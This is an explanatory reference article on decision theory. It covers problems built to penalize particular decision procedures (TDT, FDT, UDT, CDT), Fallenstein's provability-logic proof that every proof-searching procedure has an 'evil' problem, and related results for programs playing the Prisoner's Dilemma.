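TDT agents would lose money by copying the CDT agents to collect the extra $1,000. CDT agents average $501,000 only because TDT agents one-box. If TDT agents two-boxed too, both possible simulations would two-box and Omega would never fill box B. Both kinds of agent would then get $1,000, which is $499,000 less than TDT agents average by one-boxing.

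Another commenter generalizes this to any two theories that Omega might simulate with equal probability. The table gives the average for an agent who follows your theory.

| | The other theory one-boxes | The other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Your theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Your theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory's followers each get $499,000 more if it recommends one-boxing, whatever the other theory recommends. The commenter concludes that CDT is the theory making a mistake, and that its followers just lose less from it than TDT agents do. The payoffs support this conclusion. Everyone would get $1,000,000 if both theories recommended one-boxing, so CDT's two-boxing costs TDT agents $500,000 each and CDT agents $499,000 each.

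A defender of CDT would reject this way of counting, because an individual CDT agent can choose which boxes to take but not what CDT recommends. But under either count, the TDT agent has no better policy available and still ends up with less.

The result also requires the CDT agent to be sure that it isn't the simulation. As in the ordinary Newcomb problem, a CDT agent who might be the simulation has a reason to one-box. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts this on a functionalist view of consciousness, though he argues that CDT agents should take both boxes against any predictor that people could build today.

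In the coin-toss variant, a CDT agent that accepted this would assign some probability to being the simulation, in which case one-boxing would cause Omega to fill box B. If it cared about the real agent's winnings, it would one-box whenever that probability was above 1 in 1,001. Both theories would then recommend one-boxing, so there would be no penalty. Neal's argument doesn't help the TDT agent in Problem 1, though, because a CDT agent there knows that Omega simulated somebody else.

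The coin doesn't have to be fair, either. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* has Omega draw the simulated agent from a population and never mention TDT in its announcement. Let p be the probability that Omega draws a TDT agent. Returning "one-box" instead of "two-box" then gains a TDT agent p × $1,000,000 on average and costs it the $1,000 in box A, so it one-boxes whenever p is above 1/1,000. Suppose Omega draws a TDT agent once in 500 times and a CDT agent otherwise. The TDT agent averages $2,000 by one-boxing and would average $1,000 by two-boxing, while CDT agents average $3,000. CDT agents average $1,000 more than TDT agents at every p above the threshold.

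### Ten boxes and a tie-break

In Problem 2, drnickbone makes the loss much larger. Omega presents boxes numbered 1 to 10. One box holds $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one box. Omega has simulated a TDT agent in this problem many times and put the money in the box that the TDT agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, the money goes in the lowest-numbered one.

If TDT agents always took box 1, the other nine boxes would tie at a probability of zero and the money would be in box 2. If they always took box 2, the money would be in box 1. A TDT agent does better by choosing at random, but its chance of winning equals the smallest of its ten probabilities. Since the ten add up to 1, the smallest is at most 1/10, which it reaches only when all ten are equal.

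The TDT agent therefore picks each box with 10% probability. All ten boxes tie, so Omega puts the money in box 1. A CDT or EDT agent can work this out, take box 1 and win for certain.

| Number of boxes | TDT agent's best chance | TDT agent's average | Other agents get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
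| n | 1/n | $1,000,000/n | $1,000,000 |

The penalty depends on the fixed tie-break, which lets an outsider calculate where the money is. If Omega broke ties at random, the money would be equally likely to be in any of the ten boxes, so no agent could have more than a 10% chance of finding it, and the TDT agent would do as well as any other.

Omega also has to recognize an exact tie. If it ran a million simulations and chose the box that came up least often, that box would be determined by chance, and again everyone would be guessing. drnickbone suggests that Omega could prove the probabilities equal by analysing the agent's code, or could treat them as equal if a billion runs showed no significant difference. The statistical test would give the TDT agent very slightly more than a 10% chance, because the agent could favour box 1 by an amount too small to detect, which might be about a thousandth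 of a percentage point with a billion runs.

The rivals need enough computing power too. If TDT agents took box 7 very slightly less often than the other boxes, Omega would put the money there, and a rival would have to calculate TDT's probabilities as precisely as Omega does to find it. A commenter suggests that TDT agents could use this to hide the money from ordinary CDT agents. This would reduce the rivals' winnings without increasing the TDT agents' winnings, and it wouldn't work against a rival that could do the whole calculation.

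Problem 2 can also target other theories. A commenter replaces TDT with an arbitrary theory, XDT, and points out that XDT agents have at most a 10% chance of winning, while any rival with enough resources can simulate an XDT agent and find the money. The commenter wonders whether this means there is no best decision theory.

### A recipe that works for any theory

Skalse gives a simpler method that needs no tie-break. For any decision theory XDT, Skalse defines a problem, DP(XDT), in which you may take either of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and holds $2,000 otherwise. You know all of this.

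| | XDT permits taking the opaque box | XDT doesn't permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the transparent box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take the opaque box | $0 | $2,000 |

The rule refers to what XDT permits because a theory may permit more than one act. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one. Ratificationism permits an act only if it still looks best once you have decided on it, and in some problems no act passes that test, so the assumption excludes some versions of ratificationism.

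There are then three cases:

1. **XDT permits only the transparent box.** The opaque box holds $2,000. XDT's followers get $1,000, and an agent who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
2. **XDT permits only the opaque box.** The opaque box is empty. XDT's followers get nothing, and an agent who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
3. **XDT permits either box, or permits choosing between them at random.** The opaque box is empty. An agent who always takes the transparent box gets $1,000. XDT's followers can't get more than that, and they get less on average if they give the opaque box any chance at all.

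In the third case, a follower of XDT might take the transparent box with certainty and tie with the rival. (Skalse, commenting on such ties, says the opaque box contains $2,000, but by the paper's own rule it is empty.) The argument still works against XDT, because following the theory doesn't guarantee that you do as well as everyone else.

The result is stronger for a decision *procedure*, which determines exactly what its followers do. Let q be the probability that a follower of the procedure takes the opaque box, and suppose that whoever sets up the boxes leaves the opaque one empty whenever q is above zero.

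| q | The procedure's followers average | The best rival gets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $999 | $1,000 | $1 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If q is zero, the followers are $1,000 behind. If q is above zero, they average (1 − q) × $1,000, which leaves them q × $1,000 behind. They are behind in both cases, so every procedure does worse than some rival in the problem built from it.

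The row for q = 0.001 shows why minimizing the difference is a poor goal. If a procedure's followers take the opaque box once in a thousand times, they get $1 less and the rival gets $1,000 less, which cuts the rival's lead from $1,000 to $1. An agent that only wants money for itself would choose q = 0.

Some theories recommend different acts to agents who start with different beliefs. Skalse handles this by building the problem from both the theory and a particular set of prior beliefs. One could patch XDT by defining XDT+, which follows XDT everywhere except in DP(XDT), where it takes the better box. XDT+ does well in DP(XDT), but the same construction gives a problem that penalizes it, DP(XDT+).

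A commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* compares this kind of patching to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If you add an unprovable sentence to the axioms of arithmetic, the new system has another unprovable sentence. The commenter's comparison is loose, but Benja Fallenstein later gave a version of the argument in provability logic.

Skalse also explains why a common defence of CDT in Newcomb's problem doesn't apply to DP(XDT). Joyce and other causal decision theorists can say that one-boxers get rich because the predictor gave them better options, and that they then chose the worse of those options. In DP(XDT), everyone faces the same boxes, which can be set up without knowing who will choose, and each act has the same causal consequences for any agent. XDT's followers and their rivals get different amounts only because they take different boxes.

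### What FDT does in its own problem

Suppose XDT is FDT. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output of its procedure. If FDT returns "transparent", the agent gets $1,000. If FDT returns "opaque", FDT permits taking the opaque box, so the box is empty and the agent gets nothing. Choosing at random would also leave the opaque box empty, so the agent would average less than $1,000. FDT therefore recommends the transparent box.

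Since FDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000. A CDT agent can work this out and take the opaque box, and so can an EDT agent that knows it doesn't follow FDT. So agents who follow the two best-known decision theories can beat FDT agents here, and neither theory was invented for that purpose.

The FDT agent can do the same calculation, so it knows that the opaque box holds $2,000 while it takes the $1,000. Its position differs from that of someone who sensibly declines a lottery ticket that later wins. As Skalse notes, that person lacked information, but the agent's information logically entails what is in the boxes.

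An FDT agent can't get the $2,000 by changing its mind. If FDT switched boxes at this point, anyone working out its recommendation would have found that it ends up taking the opaque box, and would have left that box empty. So "transparent" is the best of the outputs FDT could return.

A causal decision theorist will reply that there are two boxes on the table, that one holds twice as much as the other, and that nothing stops the agent from taking it. The two sides are asking different questions. One holds the contents of the boxes fixed and compares acts. The other compares outputs of the procedure and lets the contents vary with the output. Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor, reverses their verdicts:

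| | Comparing acts, with the contents fixed | Comparing outputs, with contents to match | Comparing with rivals' winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent in Newcomb's problem | Chose the better act | Missed an output worth $999,000 more | $999,000 behind |
| FDT agent in DP(FDT) | Chose an act worth $1,000 less | Chose the best output | $1,000 behind |

FDT's defenders can consistently criticize the CDT agent and excuse the FDT agent, but only by comparing outputs, which is FDT's own standard. Both agents lose in the last column, which seemed neutral because it needs no theory of what would have happened otherwise.

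Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". One could equally say that DP(FDT) doesn't punish FDT agents, only people who take the transparent box. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain an isolated success by a theory known to be flawed on other grounds. They could explain the success of CDT agents in DP(FDT) this way, since they think Newcomb's problem has already shown that CDT is flawed, but a causal decision theorist will not agree that it has.

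Skalse thinks one could reasonably maintain that FDT gives the right advice here, but sees a drawback. We presumably wouldn't want to say that the CDT agent is wrong to take the $2,000. So two agents with the same boxes, the same information about how the boxes were filled and the same desire for money would both be right, despite taking different boxes. Which choice is rational would then depend on which theory an agent already follows, unless the two agents are facing different problems.

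EDT agents are in much the same position in DP(EDT). If an EDT agent knows which theory it follows, taking the opaque box would be evidence that EDT permits taking it, and therefore that the box is empty. The agent takes the $1,000 and leaves $2,000 that others could take. DP(CDT) is harder to assess because CDT gives no stable recommendation in that problem.

### A game that defeats whoever plays it

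These constructions are easy to confuse with a simpler game that a commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* calls Problem 3. Omega presents two boxes and says it has just simulated *you* in this situation and put $100 in the box the simulated you didn't take.

A deterministic agent takes the same box as its simulation and finds it empty, whatever decision theory it follows. For example, an agent that always takes the left box gets nothing, as does one that always takes the right. All deterministic agents lose the same amount, so the game doesn't penalize any one of their procedures in the comparative sense. Another commenter says that a TDT agent in this position does as well as it could, and that the presence of $100 nearby doesn't change that.

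Randomizing helps if Omega can't foresee the result of the agent's random choice. Suppose the agent and its simulation each take the left box with probability p, independently of each other. The agent wins if they choose differently, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where the agent wins half the time and averages $50. Agents who toss a fair coin therefore do better than deterministic agents, and no agent can do better than that. A commenter compares this to choosing a safe combination that a thief can't work out by thinking the way you do.

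In Problem 2, by contrast, a CDT agent could still do better than a TDT agent that randomized. Omega had simulated a TDT agent, so the CDT agent could take box 1 without affecting where the money was. If Omega had simulated whoever was playing, the money would have been in box 2 for a CDT agent that always took box 1. A predictor that models each player gives everyone the same problem, so to give agents using other procedures an advantage, it has to model a named procedure and then offer everyone the same boxes.

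A theorem in Hoang (2020), *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, uses a setup that resembles Problem 2 but also targets whoever is playing. Alice must choose one of n boxes. She isn't certain which she will take, so she assigns each box a positive probability of being her choice. Omega knows these probabilities and puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box that she thinks she has at most a 1/n chance of taking. At least one such box exists because her n probabilities add up to 1.

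Alice knows the rule, so she can work out which box holds the prize. Yet by her own estimate, she has at least a 1 − 1/n chance of taking a wrong box, or 90% with ten boxes. If she had been confident of taking the prize box, Omega would have put the prize somewhere else, so she can win only by taking a box she thought she probably wouldn't take.

Hoang's Omega doesn't pay only for acts, because two people who take the same box can get different results if they had different expectations about what they would do. Hoang points out that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Marcus Hutter, because rewards in its framework can't depend on how likely the agent thought its own act was. He adds that critics find this framework unrealistic. A real agent is part of the world it acts in, and something else in that world could study it.

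## Is there a proof that every procedure has a problem it fails?

There is a proof for one large class of idealized procedures, those that decide by searching for mathematical proofs about their situation. Benja Fallenstein gave the proof, which formalizes an argument that drnickbone and Skalse make in words. The payoffs depend on what the procedure does in this very problem, and what the procedure does depends on the payoffs, so a complete argument has to show that exactly one combination of payoffs and behavior is consistent. Fallenstein's version shows this, which the informal versions do not. A companion theorem shows how an agent with stronger axioms can win in any one of these problems.

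### Agents that prove things

Newcomb's problem can be written as two computer programs. The universe program runs the agent program to see whether it one-boxes, fills the opaque box only if it does, runs the agent again for its actual choice, and returns the payoff. The agent program can't run the universe program, because the universe would run the agent, which would run the universe, and so on forever. But the agent can have a copy of the universe's source code and try to prove statements about it, such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000".

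The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Statements, proofs and programs can all be coded as numbers, so PA can express claims about what programs do and about what PA itself proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes provability logic as a tool for investigating what such theories can express about their own provability. Its one special symbol is □, and *A primer on provability logic* explains that □X means "X is provable in PA". The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it can't prove ¬□⊥. Like Fallenstein, I'll assume that PA proves only truths, so ¬□⊥ is a truth that PA can't prove.

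For two acts and two outcomes, the pieces look like this:

- **An agent** is a pair of statements, "the agent takes act 1" and "the agent takes act 2". Exactly one is true, and the logic can prove that exactly one is.
- **A universe** is also a pair of statements, "the best outcome happens" and "the second-best outcome happens". Again, exactly one is true.
- **A decision problem** is a universe with blanks where the agent's statements go.
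- **A decision procedure** is an agent with blanks where the universe's statements go. Every blank must be inside a box, because the agent can only prove things about the universe and can't run it.

The simplest procedures have no blanks. "Always take act 1" and "always take act 2" both count as procedures in this sense.

### Why the circle has one solution

Applying a procedure to a problem produces a statement about the agent's act that refers to itself. Some self-referring statements are impossible to satisfy. For example, no statement p can satisfy "p is true exactly when p is false", though every statement satisfies "p is true exactly when p is true".

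This changes when p is inside a box. For example, p ↔ ¬□p means "p is true exactly when PA doesn't prove p". It has the solution ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, and PA can prove any other solution equivalent to this one. The fixed-point theorem generalizes this example. If every p on the right-hand side is inside a box, then there's a solution, a computer program can find it, and any two solutions are provably equivalent.

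Procedures satisfy this condition because they refer to the universe only inside boxes, so any mention of the agent's act that comes in through the universe is also inside a box. In each problem, then, every procedure in the class takes one definite act and gets one definite outcome, even when the problem refers to that procedure by name.

### What it means to pay only for acts

Fallenstein calls a problem extensional if any two agents who take the same act get the same outcome. In symbols, if a and b are the acts of two agents and P(a) is the outcome for an agent who does a, the requirement is

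(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

A problem is *provably* extensional if this formula can be proved in provability logic. Newcomb's problem, written as a universe that runs the agent, is provably extensional.

Not every problem in this framework passes, even though the agent's source code never appears in it, because a predictor could pay for what it can *prove* about an act. Suppose one agent takes act 1 unconditionally, and another takes act 1 if PA is consistent and act 2 if it isn't. PA is consistent, so both take act 1. PA proves this about the first agent but not about the second, because that would require PA to prove its own consistency. A predictor who pays for provably taking act 1 therefore pays only the first agent.

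An easy way to avoid this is to use a problem that never mentions the actual agent's act inside a box. Its payoffs then depend only on whether statements like "the agent takes act 1" are true. Two agents who act alike make the same statements true, so they must get the same outcome.

### Building the evil problem

Let T be any procedure in the class, and let the two outcomes be $2,000 and $1,000. Fallenstein's "evil" problem for T works as follows:

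1. Let b be the act that T takes in this same problem.
2. Compare b with the act a that the actual agent takes.
3. If a differs from b, pay $2,000.
4. If a matches b, pay $1,000.

In symbols, the agent gets $2,000 when ¬(a ↔ b) and $1,000 when a ↔ b.

The first step uses the fixed-point theorem because b and the problem are defined in terms of each other. When T is the agent, its act *is* b, so the problem compares b with itself and the two always match. T is therefore in a universe that provably pays $1,000. Since b is whatever T does in such a universe, b is a fixed fact about T.

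The problem is provably extensional, because the actual agent's act appears only in the comparison with b and never inside a box. Anyone who does what T does gets $1,000, even someone who has never heard of T, and anyone who does the other thing gets $2,000.

T always gets $1,000, and a constant rule, which always takes the same act, can beat it. "Always take act 2" gets $2,000 if b is act 1, and "always take act 1" gets $2,000 if b is act 2. One of these two rules must beat T, and the proof doesn't need to determine which. With ten acts instead of two, nine constant rules would beat T.

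The winning rule has an evil problem of its own:

| Procedure | What it does in its own evil problem | What it gets | A rule that gets $2,000 there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take act 1 | Act 1 | $1,000 | Always take act 2 |
| Always take act 2 | Act 2 | $1,000 | Always take act 1 |
| Any other procedure T | b | $1,000 | Always take the act that isn't b |

So within this class, no procedure does at least as well as every rival in every extensional problem. This is the strict form of the claim that every procedure can be penalized, with payoffs that depend only on acts.

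The class excludes FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, because they don't say how to work out which facts depend on which functions. It also excludes ordinary computer programs, but the construction still works for any program that is certain to return an act for every problem it reads. A universe program can contain its own description, so it can run the decision program on that description and check which act it returns. If the decision program might run forever, there may be no act for the predictor to use.

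The proof doesn't cover agents that randomize either. If T tosses a coin that the predictor can't foresee, and the predictor compares the agent's act with a separate run of T, every agent matches half the time, so no agent does better than T. But Fallenstein pointed out, in an exchange collected in *All of Benya_Fallenstein's Comments + Replies*, that T is still penalized in drnickbone's ten-box problem, which uses T's probabilities instead of a sample act.

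### How UDT loses

Fallenstein's main example is a version of UDT that Vladimir Slepnev formulated in provability logic. It follows these steps:

1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Look for a proof in PA that "if I take act 1, I get this outcome". If there is one, take act 1.
3. Otherwise, look for a proof that "if I take act 2, I get this outcome". If there is one, take act 2.
4. Otherwise, move on to the next-best outcome and repeat.
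5. If no act provably leads to any outcome, take act 1.

To move from one step to the next, the agent has to know that no proof of any length exists. Computers can't determine this in general, so this version of UDT is an ideal agent with access to an oracle.

In its own evil problem, UDT's act always matches b, so it never gets $2,000. It could prove "if I take act 1, I get $2,000" only by proving that it doesn't take act 1, since an if-then statement with a false first half counts as true. But if PA proved the if-then statement, UDT would find the proof and take act 1, and PA would have proved something false. So there's no such proof, and the same reasoning applies to act 2. UDT then looks for a proof that an act leads to $1,000, finds one for act 1, and takes act 1. The evil problem therefore pays $2,000 for act 2.

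Suppose UDT is instead given the evil problem for "always take act 1". This also pays $2,000 for act 2 and $1,000 for act 1, but UDT can easily prove that act 2 leads to $2,000, so it takes act 2. UDT does well in this problem and badly in the other, even though both pay the same amount for each act. Fallenstein explains that the difficulty of determining the payoffs can matter as well as the payoffs themselves.

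Fallenstein also notes that UDT fails here only by comparison with other agents. If UDT had returned a different act, the predictor would have found that act too, and UDT would still have got $1,000. FDT's defenders can make much the same point about the problem built from FDT with Skalse's recipe.

### How UDT wins with better axioms

Fallenstein's companion theorem looks like the opposite result. For every provably extensional problem, you can add true axioms to PA so that UDT, searching for proofs with these extra axioms, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

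The first proof of this uses axioms that simply state the payoff for each act. In UDT's evil problem, they would be "act 1 pays $1,000" and "act 2 pays $2,000". The argument has two steps:

1. With these axioms, UDT can prove that the best act leads to the best available outcome, so it will stop there if it hasn't stopped earlier.
2. If it stopped earlier at a better outcome, it would get that outcome, because true axioms prove only truths. But no agent can do better than the best available outcome. The only other way to stop early is to find a different act that is equally good.

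This is not very impressive on its own, since an agent with a complete and correct answer key should get the answer right. Following a suggestion from Paul Christiano, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that UDT does at least as well as any given rival if UDT's axioms can prove what that rival does in the problem and what it gets. UDT doesn't need to know what the other acts would yield.

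A comment under that post reports a much better version, which Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff worked out. The extra axioms only have to state that certain systems of arithmetic are consistent, so they don't have to mention the problem. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Any statement in provability logic without variables can be proved or disproved in a system far enough along this sequence. The payoff for each act in an extensional problem is given by such a statement, so UDT can find the best act if it uses a system far enough along.

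For the two-act evil problems, we can calculate how high UDT has to go:

| | Evil problem for UDT with PA | Evil problem for UDT with PA+2 |
|---|---|---|
| UDT with PA | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| UDT with PA+2 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| UDT with PA+4 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Always take act 2 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The earlier argument that UDT takes act 1 assumed that PA proves only truths, which PA can't prove about itself. PA+2 can prove that UDT with PA takes act 1, so UDT with PA+2 can prove that act 2 pays $2,000 in the first problem. But UDT with PA+2 can't prove the corresponding fact about itself, so it takes act 1 in its own evil problem. UDT with PA+4 wins in both problems but loses in a third one built from UDT with PA+4.

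### Why the theorems don't conflict

The two theorems put "for every" and "there is" in different orders:

- For every procedure, there is an extensional problem in which it fails.
- For every extensional problem, there is a version of UDT that does as well as possible.

Similarly, every lock might have a key that opens it even if no key opens every lock. The second theorem lets you choose the axioms after you've seen the problem. But once chosen, those axioms define one particular version of UDT, and the first theorem applies to that version because it lets the predictor see the axioms before choosing the problem.

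The second theorem is not trivial, even though a constant rule ("always take act 1" or "always take act 2", whichever pays more) can also win in any single extensional problem. With the consistency axioms, each extensional problem has a rung of the ladder above which UDT always chooses best. For a finite list of such problems, we can take the highest rung that any of them needs, and a single version of UDT will then choose best in all of them. A constant rule can't do this if two problems on the list have different best acts.

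The payoff axioms contain the whole answer, whereas the consistency axioms contain no information about any particular box. Anyone who trusts PA has good reason to accept all the consistency axioms, but someone still has to decide how many to include, and the right number depends on the problem. No finite number is enough for an infinite list of problems that includes the evil problem for every version of UDT.

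The second theorem also fails if the problem isn't extensional. Suppose one problem awards a prize if PA proves that the agent takes act 1, and another awards it if PA proves that the agent takes act 2. "Always take act 1" wins the first and "always take act 2" wins the second, but no procedure in the class can win both, even by reading the rules.

The reason is again Gödel's theorem. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and every boxed statement would be true. A procedure whose only information about its universe comes from boxed statements would then have the same information in both problems, so it would take the same act in both. PA can prove this. So if PA proved that a procedure takes act 1 in the first problem and act 2 in the second, it would have proved its own consistency, which it can't do. PA must therefore fail to prove at least one of the two, and the procedure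 doesn't get that prize even if it takes the right act.

This result is stronger than the evil problem in one way, because the two problems are the same for everyone instead of being built from a named procedure, and each procedure fails at least one of them. It is weaker in another way, because the predictor pays for provable acts, so two agents can do the same thing and get different amounts.

### Does the winner just think for longer?

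Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, raised the main objection in his reply to Fallenstein's comment about randomizing agents. He argued that a CDT agent that beats a UDT agent in the ten-box problem has to work out what the UDT agent would do to find the money, so it has to think for strictly longer. It's no surprise that it does better, he said, since nobody would expect UDT with ten years of computing time to always keep up with CDT with eleven. He added that the UDT agent could do just as well if someone told it what the CDT agent decides, so the CDT agent has more information but isn't wiser. He also asked whether the problem depends on a discontinuity, since a tiny change in the UDT agent's probabilities can move all the money to another box.

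The ladder of axioms supports part of this objection. UDT with PA+2 beats UDT with PA on the latter's evil problem, but the two differ only in that UDT with PA+2 can prove more. It would be odd to conclude that the weaker one reasons badly.

But the claim about computing time doesn't apply to a constant rule. "Always take act 2" gets $2,000 without simulating UDT or proving anything, and it uses less computing time than any rival. The theorem only requires that some rival does better, so the objection doesn't refute it.

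The constant rule wins without having a reason for its choice, just as an alphabetical rule wins Newcomb's problem when the options happen to have the right names. To choose the winning constant rule on purpose, you would have to know b, which would require working out what T does. So Christiano's point applies one step earlier, to whoever picks the rule. I think this leaves the theorem intact but makes the defeat a less serious objection to T, because nobody could recommend the winning rule in general.

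Whether a tip would let T catch up depends on how the predictor determines b. If b is what T does *without* the tip, T can follow the tip "act 2 pays $2,000" and collect the money. This is essentially what happens when we add an axiom to UDT. But suppose b is what T does *after* hearing the tip. If T takes act 2, then b is act 2 and act 2 pays $1,000, so the tip was false. In this case, T can't receive a true tip of this kind and also follow it.

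A later comment in the same discussion describes a case like this, in which UDT replaces TDT in drnickbone's Problem 1 and the simulated UDT agent is told that the CDT agent two-boxes. The UDT agent still one-boxes and ends up $1,000 behind. Knowing what is in the boxes doesn't help FDT either in the problem that Skalse's recipe builds from FDT. So the objection is right about UDT with weak axioms, which lacks a proof that a stronger agent has, but it doesn't explain every case in which a procedure loses in a problem built from that procedure.

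### The same question for programs that play each other

A similar question comes up in game theory, where another program takes the predictor's place. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program either cooperates or defects. Suppose two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a program that defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

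No program does as well against every opponent as any other program could. For any program X, one can write an opponent Y that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X then gets at most 1 point against Y, while a different program that defects gets 3. Y examines the other program's code, not its move, so it penalizes X for its procedure.

Barasz and colleagues also consider a narrower class, "modal agents", which act only on what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour. FairBot, for example, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Modal agents can't punish a program for its source code, because they treat any two programs that provably behave alike the same. Even so, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, a third modal agent exists that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

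Their most vivid example is TrollBot, which cooperates with you if and only if PA proves that you would cooperate with DefectBot, a program that always defects. You have nothing to gain by cooperating with DefectBot, so TrollBot rewards a foolish move in a different game. This resembles Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor pays for two-boxing in a problem that the agent isn't facing.

WaitFairBot, another family of opponents, is closer to the evil problems for UDT. Each member is a version of FairBot with a number K, and with a higher K it relies on a stronger consistency assumption before it cooperates. Barasz and colleagues report that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, but they only sketch the proof. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot at every K,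 but it gets 0 points against DefectBot. As with UDT, a fixed agent has fixed predictive power, and someone can design an opponent that exceeds it.

Barasz and colleagues cite similar earlier results by the economists Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992) on the impossibility of optimal play among machines that can read each other's code. They argue that one shouldn't expect to meet a TrollBot in nature, and that their program PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits CooperateBot, may be good enough against the opponents one would expect. They leave open whether any natural definition of "optimal" is weak enough for some modal agent to satisfy and strong enough to be worth satisfying.

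## Which constructions fall apart when the details are filled in?

Benja Fallenstein's theorem guarantees exactly one consistent outcome for procedures that search for proofs. Most of the other constructions are short, informal descriptions of what Omega does, and such a description can specify a set-up that nobody could build. The problems built from TDT and FDT still work when the details are filled in, but the one built from CDT with Skalse's recipe does not, because there is no consistent way to fill its boxes. Predictors that pay everyone except the followers of one theory also have a problem, since no computer program can recognize every follower.

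### Does Omega have to simulate itself?

In drnickbone's Problem 1, Omega announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. A commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* sees a regress here. The announcement is part of the problem, so the simulated agent hears it too. If it's true inside the simulation, there was an earlier simulation whose agent also heard it, and so on. If it's false there, Omega lied to the simulated agent, and the two agents didn't face the same problem.

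The construction would fail if it involved a lie. Suppose the simulated agent really faced an ordinary Newcomb's problem and took one box, so box B is full. The real TDT agent knows this and knows that its own problem is different, so it can safely take both boxes and get $1,001,000 like everyone else. The ten-box problem would fail in the same way, because the real TDT agent could work out that the money is in box 1 and take it.

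But the same objection would sink Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor works by simulation, since the simulated agent there also hears that somebody has made a prediction. Another commenter notices this and concludes that there must be a way to set the problem up properly. There is, because Omega only needs to know what the simulated agent *chooses*. Nobody ever opens a simulated box, so nobody has to work out what is inside it:

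1. Omega writes a text, D, that describes the boxes. According to D, box B holds $1,000,000 if TDT returns "one-box" when given D, and is empty otherwise.
2. Omega runs TDT once on D and notes the answer.
3. Omega fills box B to match.
4. Omega hands D to the real agent.

There is only one simulation, and it contains a text about Omega rather than another Omega. D refers to itself, but so does "this sentence has five words", and programmers have standard ways to write a program that contains its own source code. One commenter writes Problem 1 as a short program of this kind, which passes its own source code to a TDT function to fill the box, then to the real agent's function to get the actual choice.

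Like Fallenstein's agents, TDT has to reason about D instead of running the whole set-up. It can prove that it gets $1,000,000 if it returns "one-box" and $1,000 if it returns "two-box", which is enough for it to decide.

Omega can also avoid lying by making an announcement that is true whether it is heard inside or outside a simulation. drnickbone suggests starting with "You may be one of my simulations. But if not, then..." and continuing as before. Another commenter has Omega describe every agent's role in the third person and add that the listener might be any of them.

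The repair assumes that the real and simulated agents receive the same input. A commenter proposes a program that first checks whether it's in a simulation, perhaps by comparing star maps or counting the memory errors that cosmic rays cause. It would take one box if it was in a simulation and both boxes if it wasn't. If the check worked, the program would defeat Omega in Problem 1 and the predictor in Newcomb's problem. drnickbone replies that these problems usually take place in a sealed room and that Omega has enough computing power to imitate whatever the agent remembers. If the agent is a deterministic program and D is its only input, it has no way to tell whether it's in a simulation.

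So the regress doesn't defeat any of the constructions, but it shows that they depend on the named procedure returning an answer when it reads a description that mentions that answer.

### What does CDT do in the problem built from CDT?

Skalse mentions DP(CDT) but doesn't work it out, so the analysis here is original to this reference. The agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if CDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. A CDT agent that assigns probability p to the opaque box being full values that box at p × $2,000.

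Suppose the agent starts at p = 1/2. Both boxes are then worth $1,000, so CDT permits either one. But if CDT permits the opaque box, that box is empty. The agent can work this out, so CDT now permits only the transparent box. But then the opaque box holds $2,000. The agent can work this out too, so CDT permits the opaque box again.

| Agent's probability that the opaque box is full | What CDT permits | What Omega must put in the opaque box |
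|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Only the transparent box | $2,000 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Either box | Nothing |
| Above 1/2 | Only the opaque box | Nothing |

An agent with accurate beliefs would be certain that the box is full in the first row and that it's empty in the other two. Neither belief is consistent with its row, so no probability is stable.

This is worse than the instability in Death in Damascus, where a CDT agent can at least settle into a state of belief in which both cities look equally good. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* describes a variant in which the agent has no such state available. Death now foresees how any state of indecision will turn out, so an undecided agent is certain to die. But the agent doesn't know where Death is waiting, so it thinks a firm decision for either city would give it a 50% chance of survival. Indecision therefore looks worse than either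 decision, but as soon as the agent decides on one city, the other looks better.

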